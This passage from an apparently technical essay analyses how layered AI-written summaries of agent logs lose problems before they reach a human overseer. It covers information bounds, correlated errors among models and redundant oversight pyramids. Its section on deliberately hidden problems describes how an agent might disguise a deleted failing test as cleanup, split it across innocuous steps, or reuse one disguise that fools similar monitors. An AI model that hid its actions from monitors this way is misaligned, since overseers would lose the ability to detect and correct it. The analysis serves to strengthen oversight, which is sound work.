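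A summarizer with outside facts about these particular logs can exceed even that limit. Suppose a log records only that an agent ran "cleanup script 7", and a security bulletin warns that this script deletes backups. A second-level summarizer that has read the bulletin can report the problem, which nobody could have found from the logs or the first-level summaries alone. The limit is then I(Q;X,W), where W is the bulletin.

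If everyone has the bulletin, the inequality works again in a conditional form. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this form to limit how much private data can leak through a series of AI agents. If the levels form a Markov chain once W is known, then

I(Q;T₂|W) ≤ I(Q;T₁|W)

W has to be the same on both sides of the inequality. A summary that reads "same fault as in ticket 88" is nearly useless to an outsider but may be decisive for someone who has the ticket. If we compared a first-level summary read without the ticket to a second-level summary read with it, the second level could seem to have created information. The same effect appears in the privacy analysis. When agents hold independent private data, one agent's output reveals at least as much about its own data to someone who knows the earlier agents' data as to someone who doesn't.

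### Information a reader can use

Summaries still help, which is why people write them. An overseer with only an afternoon learns more from a good one-page report than from 10,000 logs, even though the report contains less information.

The standard reply is a simulation argument, which *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) sets out for messages between AI agents. Someone who has the source can write the same summary from it and then apply any rule for answering a question from that summary, with the same error rate. The best possible error rate from the source is therefore no higher than the best possible rate from the summary. But the argument assumes a reader who can do all the summarizing alone, which in the running example means reading for 417 hours first.

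Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. V must allow the reader to ignore a text. The *V-information* in a text T about Q is

I_V(T→Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q|T)

Here H_V(Q|T) is the lowest average −log₂ p that any rule in V can achieve given the text T, where p is the probability the rule assigns to the correct answer. H_V(Q) is the same quantity without the text. If V includes every possible rule, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

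When V is limited, processing can increase V-information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted message has almost no V-information for a reader who can't break the code, so nearly all of the V-information comes from decrypting it.

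The same calculation shows why summaries help an overseer. Suppose the overseer has time to read only one text, no longer than a log. A log chosen at random yields at most 0.0114 bits about which logs contain problems. A top summary that plainly lists the surviving reports could yield 88 bits, if each level misses 5% and there are no false alarms. Four levels of summarizing can therefore greatly increase what the overseer learns in the time available, even though they cut the total information from 114 bits to 88.

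Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, argues that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. This description is better, since the theorem is about mutual information and still holds for it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea of limited observers with a measure of what they can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information.

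Mutual information can also overstate what a reader gets. A level that reported a problem in every clean log and none in the other ten would preserve all 114 bits, but it would badly mislead any overseer who didn't know the reports were reversed. A reader can also fail to extract the answer from a complete and correct message. Chu and Shen sent a language model a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in compressed form, along with the number of the entry to look up. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, and in all 25 when the limit was raised to 32,768.

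Every summarizer above the first level is a limited reader of the summaries below it, so its miss rate depends partly on how those summaries are written. A problem stated plainly in the first sentence is more likely to make it into the next summary than the same problem in a subordinate clause. A miss rate measured with one summarizer at the level below may not hold with another.

Experiments with AI agents show both sides of the trade-off. Yu and colleagues compared teams connected by relays with a single agent that followed the same plan and kept all the information in its context. In simulated household tasks, where a relay needs to state little more than where an object is, relays raised the success rate by 19.4 percentage points for the weakest model and 2.3 points for the strongest. In a travel-planning test, where the hard constraints depended on details from the whole itinerary, relays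 raised the pass rate by 1.7 points for the weakest model and lowered it by 23.3 points for the strongest. Deliberately leaving needed details out of the relays reduced success for all three models.

They explain the results by modeling a relay's benefit as H(M|m) − βΔ, where H(M|m) is the amount of context the relay removes and β, the weight on Δ, grows with the reader's capability. They do not measure β directly, so the formula explains the direction of the results better than their size. If the pattern carries over to oversight, a stronger overseer gains less from compression and loses more from each omission.

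Tran and Kiela reach a compatible result from the opposite direction. When they gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens, the single agents did as well or better on questions that required combining several facts, except at the smallest budget. They then replaced random tokens in the input. The single agent stayed ahead with 30% replaced, but a team working in sequence was clearly better with 70% replaced. The single agent and the team started from the same damaged text, so an ideal single agent would have done at least as well as the team. The reversal therefore shows that the actual single agent used its input badly.

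Measuring how much information a summary keeps is difficult for the same reason. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates the mutual information between documents and their compressed versions, given a question, and finds that larger models keep more. However, the estimate can't exceed log N, where N is the number of documents compared. A score at that ceiling means that each summary can be matched to its own document, which can easily be true even when the summary omits a fact the overseer needs.

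### How fast information has to shrink

A *strong data processing inequality* puts a number on the loss:

I(Q;T₂) ≤ η · I(Q;T₁)

The *contraction coefficient* η is a property of the level's channel. It is the largest share of the information in its input that the channel could pass on, for any question and any mix of inputs. Applying the inequality at every level gives a limit for the chain:

I(Q;T₄) ≤ η₁η₂η₃η₄ · I(Q;X)

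An erasure channel with erasure probability e has η = 1 − e, because the input arrives intact with probability 1 − e and is otherwise lost. For a symmetric channel with flip probability ε, Makur and Zheng give η = (1 − 2ε)².

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) shows that η equals the largest possible squared correlation between a function of the input and a function of the output. For a level that omits problems but never invents them, the squared correlation between input and output is (1 − p)(1 − m)/(1 − p(1 − m)), where p is the share of logs that contain a problem. This rises toward 1 − m as problems become rarer, so η = 1 − m.

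| Kind of error, at a rate of 5% | η | Most information that four levels can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Visible erasure | 0.95 | 81% |
| Omission only | 0.95 | 81% |
| Symmetric flip | 0.81 | 43% |

For omissions, the limit falls at the same rate as the survival law sᴸ. These upper limits can be loose. With m = 5% and f = 0.1%, η is about 0.935 per level, so four levels could keep at most 77% of the information, or 87 bits. In the earlier table they keep only 58 bits, because η allows for the most favorable mix of inputs, and one problem in 1,000 logs is much less favorable.

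Attard (2026), in *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, lists the conditions for concluding that information decays geometrically. The stages must form a Markov chain, and their contraction coefficients must all stay within a single bound below 1. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) assumes such a contraction for long chains of reasoning in language models and derives exponential decay from it, but does not derive the coefficient for any real model. The paper suggests estimating it by measuring the error rate after each step and fitting an exponential curve where the decay looks roughly geometric. This would give a useful estimate for a chain of summaries, but it can't test whether the decay is exponential, because the fit leaves out any range where the decay doesn't look geometric.

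The requirement that η be below 1 is a serious obstacle for text. With finitely many possible inputs and outputs, η is below 1 only if every two inputs have at least one possible output in common. A summarizer accepts an enormous range of texts, and η equals 1 if even one pair of them can never produce the same summary. A log of a routine update and a log of a fire in a data center might be such a pair. The strong inequality is then no stronger than the plain one, even if the summarizer drops every subtle problem. A language model that samples its words may give every text some tiny probability, which would bring η slightly below 1 but make no practical difference.

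One solution is to apply the coefficient to a single kind of problem, using a two-by-two table for each level. This assumes that a level's treatment of a log depends only on whether its input reports the problem, not on how the report is worded. Polyanskiy and Wu describe another option, replacing the coefficient with a curve that shows the most information a channel's output can carry for each amount in its input. The curve can show a loss even when η is 1, but using it would require estimating a whole function for every level.

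The product also applies only when there is a single route from each log to the top. Polyanskiy and Wu extend the result to networks with several routes, where the limit is the probability that at least one route stays open if every node fails independently with probability 1 − η. With η = 0.95 at each level, the limit is 81% for one four-level chain and 97% if the overseer reads two separate chains of that length.

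### Adding up losses in a running summary

Contraction coefficients can prove that a chain loses information, but they can't prove that it keeps any. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, derive a bound in the other direction for *incremental summarization*, where a model reads a long text in pieces and rewrites one memory of limited length after each piece. They measure the loss after t updates as I(Y;Hₜ|zₜ), where Hₜ is everything read so far, zₜ is the memory and Y is the answer that someone will need later. This loss is the sum of two parts. One is what the latest update dropped from the old memory and the new piece. The other comes from earlier updates and is no larger than the total loss was one step before. If no update loses more than ε, then

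I(Y;Hₜ|zₜ) ≤ tε

In one test, a model read up to 25 pieces of a research paper and then answered five questions with four options each. The answers contain at most 10 bits. If each update lost no more than 0.1 bits, the model would lose at most 2.5 bits over 25 updates. At 0.4 bits per update, the bound reaches 10 bits, so it no longer rules out losing all the information about the answers.

The loss can also be zero after any number of updates, if the memory has room for everything the text so far implies about the answer and if the old memory and the new piece are enough to update it. A memory of K tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size N can hold at most K log₂ N + 1 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, OpenAI's limit of 192 tokens allows about 3,200 bits, while naming ten logs out of 10,000 takes 111 bits. In principle, the running example has room for a lossless top summary, but the theorem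 does not show that any real summarizer will write it.

A summarizer that makes the best choice at each step can still end up with a poor summary. Jeong and colleagues prove that a memory can score perfectly after the first piece of input by keeping everything relevant and filling the remaining space with trivia, which leaves too little room for later pieces. In their test, a model trained on the best of eight candidate memories at every update scored 29%, compared with 31% for simple prompting. Correct answers earned a point, wrong ones lost a third of a point, and the model could abstain. Training that also gave each update credit for later results scored 66%.

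That training also rewarded memories for staying close to what the model had just read. Without this reward, the score fell to 52%. A reward for information about the answer does not penalize invention, since a memory can be sufficient for Y and fill the rest of its space with plausible but false details.

The additive rule also applies to a pyramid. Repeating the proof from the start of this section at each level shows that the total loss is exactly the sum of the losses at each level, which is 26 bits in the example without false alarms. Every log in the pyramid goes through four levels, whereas a running summary that took in ten logs at a time would need 1,000 updates, and a problem in the first ten logs would have to survive all of them. For a 90% chance of that, each update could miss at most about one problem in 9,500, compared with one in 38 at each level of the pyramid. A problem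 in the last ten logs has to survive only one update, so a running summary favors recent material. However, it lets the summarizer read each new log with some memory of the earlier ones, which the separate branches of a pyramid do not.

Errors in a running summary can fade if the question is about the current state of something that keeps changing. Polyanskiy and Wu cite work by Boyen and Koller on tracking such a state with approximate beliefs. Each old error shrinks by a factor η at every step, so the total never exceeds 1/(1 − η) times the error added in one step, or ten times when η is 0.9. This helps an overseer who asks whether a server is down now, but not one who asks whether an agent deleted a test last month, because later logs may not record the deletion.

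### From bits to detection

An overseer doesn't need bits as such, but has to decide whether to act. Any rule for deciding amounts to a set of top summaries that lead to action. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. Applied to the top summaries that appear when there is a problem and those that appear when there is none, it gives a limit that holds for every overseer:

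chance of acting on a problem − chance of acting without one ≤ total variation distance

If the two cases are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − total variation distance)/2.

For a single log in the two-by-two model, the distance at the top is |S − F|. With m = 5% and f = 0.1% at each of four levels, this distance is 0.81. An overseer willing to act on 1% of clean logs can therefore detect at most 82% of the problems, however carefully they read the top summary.

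When only one log in 1,000 contains a problem, only 18% of the reports of a problem are correct. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore to ignore every report, which is wrong for just one log in 1,000 but detects no problems. Acting on a report makes sense if missing a problem is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same limit applies to questions about the whole batch. Suppose the overseer can't open any logs and wants to know whether the batch contains ten problems or none. Without false alarms, a single report would show that the batch contains ten, and the total variation distance is almost 1. With 0.1% false alarms per level, a clean batch produces about 37 reports, give or take six, and a batch with ten problems produces about 45. The distance falls to about 0.5. If both kinds of batch are equally likely, even the best overseer will be wrong about a quarter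 of the time.

Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to information. It states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D/2), where D is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that averages to mutual information. Jeong and colleagues use it to limit how much reward an agent can lose by acting on a memory instead of the full history:

expected loss ≤ √2 · R/(1 − γ)² · √(largest information loss at any step)

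Rewards lie between −R and R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Because the bound grows with the square root of the information loss, it is useful only when that loss is very small. With γ = 0.9, the value used in training, the bound reaches 20R, the largest possible loss of reward, at an information loss of 0.02 nats, and above that it guarantees nothing.

When problems are rare, small information losses can be misleading. Whether a given log contains a problem carries only 0.0114 bits of information, or about 0.008 nats. A chain that dropped every problem would lose no more than that per log, which is less than half the loss that would make the bound uninformative for a single decision about that log. An operator who sets a tolerance in bits has to compare it with those 0.0114 bits, or measure misses and false alarms directly.

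## Correlated errors across levels and between summarizers

The multiplicative law sᴸ assumes that every problem has the same chance of surviving each level, regardless of what has happened to it or to other problems so far. Real errors are correlated in three ways. Some problems may be hard to recognize at every level, in which case the law underestimates survival. Several problems may be lost together in one run, which leaves the average unchanged but makes losing all of them far more likely. Summarizers that work in parallel may miss the same problems, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The calculations below use an average miss rate of 10% per level, at which the law predicts that 65.6% of problems survive four levels.

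### Problems that are hard at every level

Suppose that 90% of problems are so plain that every level passes them on, and 10% are so subtle that no level does. Any level tested on a fresh sample of problems will miss 10% of them. But in a chain of four levels, the first removes all the subtle problems and the other three pass on everything they receive. The overseer gets 90% of the problems, instead of the 65.6% that would get through if the levels' errors were independent.

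More generally, let p be the survival rate of one particular problem, the same at every level. It survives L levels with probability pᴸ, so the expected fraction of problems that survive is E[pᴸ], where E stands for the average over problems. Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, gives

E[pᴸ] ≥ (E[p])ᴸ

For two levels, the gap between the two sides equals the variance of p, so more problems survive when p varies more from problem to problem.

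Most problems are neither unmissable nor invisible. A common way to model the range between is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derives the formula needed here for a different purpose, the chance that a language model fails at the same task k times in a row. With survival in place of failure and levels in place of attempts, it becomes

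E[pᴸ] = Γ(a + b) Γ(a + L) / (Γ(a) Γ(a + b + L))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the average survival rate is 90%, and the formula for four levels reduces to 0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × 3.9/4, or about 81%.

| Levels | Same rate for every problem | Beta-distributed rates | Plain and invisible problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
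| 2 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 76% | 90% |
| 16 | 19% | 71% | 90% |

In the beta column, survival falls roughly as a power law, L⁻ᵇ. Each time the number of levels doubles, about 7% fewer problems get through.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove when a mixture of exponential decays adds up to a power law. For summaries, the result depends on the problems that are almost impossible to miss, because survival follows a power law only if the density of problems with miss rate m behaves like mᵇ⁻¹ as m approaches zero. If even the plainest problem had a 2% chance of disappearing at each level, survival would eventually fall exponentially again. This hardly matters over four levels. But in a running summary with 1,000 updates, 47% of the problems in the first logs would survive under the beta distribution,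 and practically none would survive with a minimum miss rate of 2%.

The items that survive each level are a selected group, which makes measured miss rates hard to interpret. *Heterogeneity's ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect in populations of people, animals and machines. The members at highest risk leave first, so a cohort's death rate can follow a different pattern from the risk of any individual in it. *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, by Fader, Hardie and colleagues, discusses a model in which the share of customers who renew rises every year even though no individual customer becomes more loyal.

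If survival rates across problems follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the rates among problems that have survived n levels follow a beta distribution with parameters a + n and b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for tasks that a model has left unsolved after n rounds. In the example, the four levels miss 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% of the problems that reach them, although all four summarizers are equally good.

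An operator can therefore get three different forecasts from the same pyramid:

- Testing each level on fresh problems gives 10% four times, and a forecast of 66%.
- Testing each level on the problems that actually reach it gives the four falling rates, whose product is the correct 81%.
- Testing only the top level on what reaches it gives 2.5%. Assuming the same rate for the lower levels gives a forecast of 90%, which is too high.

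If problems differ in this way, the overseer can tolerate worse summarizers than the multiplicative law suggests. The table gives the highest average miss rate per level, measured on fresh problems, at which a given share of problems still gets through four levels. In the beta column, a + b = 1.

| Problems to deliver | Same rate for every problem | Beta-distributed rates | Plain and invisible problems |
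|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 1% |

Jensen's inequality applies because a problem has the same p at every level. If problems that are easy to catch at one level are hard to catch at another, fewer can reach the top than the multiplicative law predicts. For example, if four levels each miss a different tenth of the problems, only 60% reach the top. A measured miss rate of 10% at each of four levels is thus compatible with anywhere from 60% to 90% of problems reaching the top, and the operator can't narrow that range without following individual problems through the levels.

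### Problems that disappear together

At a survival rate of 65.6%, an average of 6.6 of the ten problems in the running example reach the overseer. If they survive independently, the chance that none reach the overseer is 0.344¹⁰, or about 2 in 100,000. But if all ten logs record the same kind of fault, and on any given run the summarizers either report all ten or omit all ten, that chance rises to 34%, even though the average is still 6.6.

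If a cause common to all ten problems accounts for only a tenth of each one's chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all ten is 3.4%, about 1,500 times what it would be if the losses were independent.

In a pyramid of summaries, every problem has to pass through the top summary, so a single error there can lose all of them at once. Suppose the lower three levels make independent errors, but the top level's 10% miss rate consists of runs in which the last summarizer drops the whole list of problems, perhaps to make room for a progress report. Then one run in ten reports none of the problems.

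The usual measure of this effect is the correlation ρ between the fates of two problems. With n problems and a survival rate S, the variance of the number that arrive is

nS(1 − S) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The last factor is 1 when the problems are independent and n when they all share the same outcome. At ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation in the example rises from 1.5 problems to 2.5.

Whether this hurts depends on what the overseer wants. The table compares the highest tolerable miss rates per level for ten problems and four levels.

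| Goal | Independent problems | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance that at least one problem arrives | 28.7% | 1.3% |
| Nine of the ten arrive on average | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 90% chance that all ten arrive | 0.26% | 2.6% |

If errors are correlated so that a run of summaries keeps either all ten problems or none, an overseer who needs only one warning sign to get through loses nearly all the tolerance for error that ten separate chances seemed to offer. An overseer who needs the complete list is better off, because the ten problems no longer have to survive independently.

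Running the summarizers again on the same logs helps separate problems missed by chance from problems that are intrinsically hard to recognize. If every miss is due to chance in that run, a second run raises total detection from 65.6% to 88.2%. If the missed problems are ones that no level ever recognizes, the second run finds the same 90% as the first. Measuring miss rates also requires repeated runs. When ten staged problems are either all reported or all lost together, a test run that reports all ten is closer to one success than to ten, and a handful of such runs gives little information about a miss rate of a few percent.

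### Parallel pyramids with the same blind spot

An operator could build several complete pyramids from the same logs and give the overseer all the top summaries. A problem then fails to reach the overseer only if every top summary omits it. If each pyramid delivers 65.6% of problems and their errors are independent, three pyramids together deliver 1 − 0.344³, or 95.9%. But if the three pyramids are copies, and the summarizer always misses the same 10% of problems and reports the rest, they deliver 90%, the same as one pyramid.

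| Pyramids | Independent errors | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 90% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% |

Beta-distributed problems fall in between. One pyramid delivers 81% and three deliver 88%, because a repeat run recovers some of the moderately hard problems but few of the very hard ones.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. If q is the chance that one pyramid misses a particular problem, the chance that all three miss it is q³, and E[q³] is at least (E[q])³, so the overseer misses at least as many problems as the average q would suggest. By the same inequality, differences in difficulty help problems survive a chain of summaries but make a backup chain less useful.

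Software engineers learned in the 1980s that programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. They had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program, each version would have different faults. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million random test cases on every program. Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases, but several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some cases, eight programs failed. The students had been told not to discuss the work with one another, but they had all found the same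 parts of it difficult.

In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other safety systems have standard models for backups that fail together. The simplest is the beta-factor model. (Its β has nothing to do with the beta distribution.) As a risk-assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets it out, each component's failure probability Q splits into two parts:

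Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part is the component's own, and the second comes from events that disable every component in the group at once. Applied to three pyramids that each miss 10% of problems, with β = 0.1, the chance that all three miss a problem is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³ = 1% + 0.07%

If the pyramids failed independently, they would all miss together 0.1% of the time. When they share a tenth of their failures, that rate is about ten times higher. Adding more pyramids can't push it below βQ, the rate of shared failures, which is 1% here. Lowering that limit requires making each pyramid better or reducing what they share.

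The handbook calls the beta-factor model useful when data are scarce, but the regulator's own plant models use a more detailed version with *alpha factors*. Here αₖ is the share of failure events that disable exactly k components. For three components of which one has to work, the probability of failure is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

The middle term covers cases where one event disables two components and the third fails independently. With α₁ = 0.8 and the other two factors at 0.1, three pyramids that each miss 10% of problems would all miss the same problem 1.2% of the time. An operator could estimate these factors by staging problems and counting how many pyramids miss each one.

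Pairwise failure rates do not determine how often larger groups fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ for larger groups. Suppose three pyramids each miss 10% of problems, and any two of them both miss 2%. All three could miss anywhere from 0% of problems, if each pair overlaps on different ones, to 2%, if every pair overlaps on the same ones.

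*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a beta factor to language models in a task where omissions count as failures. Three models read images of pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. A majority vote then decided which statements to keep. The vote keeps a statement if only one model omits it, but loses it if two do.

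For substances with two or more hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The vote among the three models failed once, when a server error had removed Gemini's answer. If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence that the models' omissions are unrelated, since all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. With so few substances, there would be no overlap by chance more than half the time.

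Their analysis also includes failures of the step that combines the answers. A 5% failure rate at this step removes most of the advantage over the middle model. The same applies to a summarizer that merges three top summaries into one. If it misses 5% of the problems they contain, the three independent pyramids deliver 91% of the problems to the overseer instead of 96%. The overseer would do better to spend a few extra minutes reading all three summaries.

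### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, as well as 20 models' ratings of how well the resume matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

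That measure is not very informative about omissions. A multiple-choice question has many wrong answers, but there is only one way to leave out a problem, so two summarizers that both miss it always "agree". The overseer needs to know how often both miss it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come a little closer with a measure of similarity called CAPA. It takes the probability that two models give the same answer, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means agreement no greater than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Goel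 and colleagues warn that overseers may come to rely on AI just as AI systems' blind spots converge. They tested only multiple-choice questions, because measuring similarity between free texts is much harder.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on panels of models that judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The Kish formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

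n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the same factor that inflated the variance for problems with a shared fate. The nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and at this correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

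Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a method for labeling products in online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This panel still beat each of its judges, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member on most tasks.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 when they chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies hardly reduced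 the correlation, but combining a frontier model with a small open-weight model lowered it to 0.07.

Correlations of this kind can be turned into detection rates. If two pyramids each miss a fraction q of the problems, and their misses correlate at ρ, both miss

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The table applies this to two pyramids that each deliver 65.6%.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Problems reported by at least one of two pyramids |
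|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 88% |
| One frontier and one small model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 87% |
| Ten judges from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 83% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 79% |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 76% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 66% |

At the highest measured correlation, the second pyramid provides less than half the benefit it would if its errors were independent of the first's. The shortfall is relatively larger for accurate summarizers. Two independent pyramids that each miss 8% of problems would both miss 0.6%. At a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss 4.8%, so the second pyramid reduces losses by less than half.

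The table is based on the untested assumption that whole pyramids correlate as strongly as single judgments do. A judge answers a question about a given text, whereas a summarizer must decide unprompted what to mention. Omissions could correlate more strongly than judgments if models rank importance similarly, or less strongly if the choice is partly arbitrary.

Some published correlations are also too high for this purpose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But a forecast of 70% is off by 30 points if the event happens and by 70 points in the other direction if it doesn't, so even two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have strongly correlated errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) provides a more direct sign of shared blind spots. All 37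 models in the study gave wrong answers to 160 of about 12,000 difficult questions. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these. The rest are equivalent to problems that no combination of the 37 models would have reported.

### Problems hidden on purpose

All these models treat how hard a problem is to detect as a matter of chance, but an agent can deliberately make a problem harder to detect. If it wants to hide that it deleted a failing test, it might describe the deletion as routine cleanup, spread it over several harmless-looking steps, or bury it in a long list of real improvements.

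A low average miss rate then doesn't guarantee a low miss rate for every kind of problem. Suppose a summarizer misses 5% of the problems in a large test, and a fraction w of the test problems are of one kind. Its miss rate for that kind can be as high as 5%/w, up to 100%. If the kind makes up half the test, the miss rate for that kind is at most 10%. If it makes up 5% or less, the summarizer could miss every case and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. If the test contains no concealed problems, the result puts no limit on how many of them the summarizer misses.

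Tunctürk and colleagues compute a system's reliability in ordinary use as an average over input types, weighted by how often each type occurs. Their small Qwen model never failed on substances with one hazard statement and failed in 43% of runs on substances with several. If four substances in five have several statements, the overall failure rate is about 34%. But someone who wanted the model to fail would submit only substances with several statements, and the failure rate would be 43% whatever the usual mix. An agent that can describe its actions in many ways can likewise look for the description with the highest miss rate.

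Concealment makes each of the three dependences more harmful. The first-level summary usually omits a successfully disguised problem, so better summarizers higher up can't recover it. An agent that finds a disguise that works can use it in all ten logs, so that all ten problems are caught or missed together. A disguise that works on one model may well work on another with similar blind spots, which removes the benefit of a parallel pyramid.

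Monitoring the average correlation between summarizers wouldn't reliably expose this. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most of a panel shares from errors concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup. When they concentrated errors in a subgroup, the measured correlation could fall while the panel's majority decisions became less reliable. For widely shared errors, they give less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together, and for a vulnerable subgroup, they count only support from judges outside it. Neither rule worked best in both situations, so they recommend choosing between them with a small set of trusted examples. Those examples would have to include well-concealed problems to be useful against concealment.

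Blind spots can also have this effect when nobody intends to hide anything. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. If an agent treats deleting a failing test as routine, a summarizer built from a similar model may do the same and omit the deletion as unimportant.

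A guarantee would require knowing the survival rate of the best-disguised problem the agent can produce. When testers try to slip problems past the summarizers, the lowest survival rate they find is only an upper bound on this rate, because a cleverer agent might find a lower one.

### Where to put different models

Correlated errors between levels help the overseer, because when levels share a blind spot, the problems a higher level would miss have already been lost below it. If parallel pyramids have correlated errors, however, the overseer misses problems that a different summarizer would have reported. An operator with several models can therefore get very different results depending on how the models are arranged.

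Suppose three models, A, B and C, each always miss 10% of the problems and always recognize the rest, and no problem is missed by more than one model. If each model writes every summary in its own pyramid, each pyramid delivers 90% of the problems, and together the three deliver all of them. If all three pyramids instead use A at the first level, B at the second, C at the third and A again at the fourth, every pyramid loses the same 30%, so the overseer sees only 70% however many pyramids there are. Both designs use the same number of summaries, but the second delivers less than a single pyramid written entirely by A, which would deliver 90%.

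Real blind spots overlap and aren't sharply defined, so the difference will be smaller in practice. An operator may also have good reasons to mix models within a pyramid, such as saving an expensive model for the upper levels. If the stronger model catches nearly everything the weaker one does, mixing them adds few new blind spots.

Correlation between pyramids has the opposite effect on false alarms. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per level produced 37 false reports. Three pyramids with different false alarms would give the overseer up to 111 false reports to check, while three with the same false alarms would still give 37. Using different models for the pyramids therefore catches more real problems but also creates more checking, and the operator has to allow for both when deciding whether the overseer can handle a third pyramid.

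## Summary length and competition for space

The calculations so far treated a level's miss rate as a fixed property of the summarizer. In practice it also depends on the length of the summary and how much material it has to cover. A model that reports every problem in a summary of two logs may leave some out when it has to cover a hundred logs in the same number of words.

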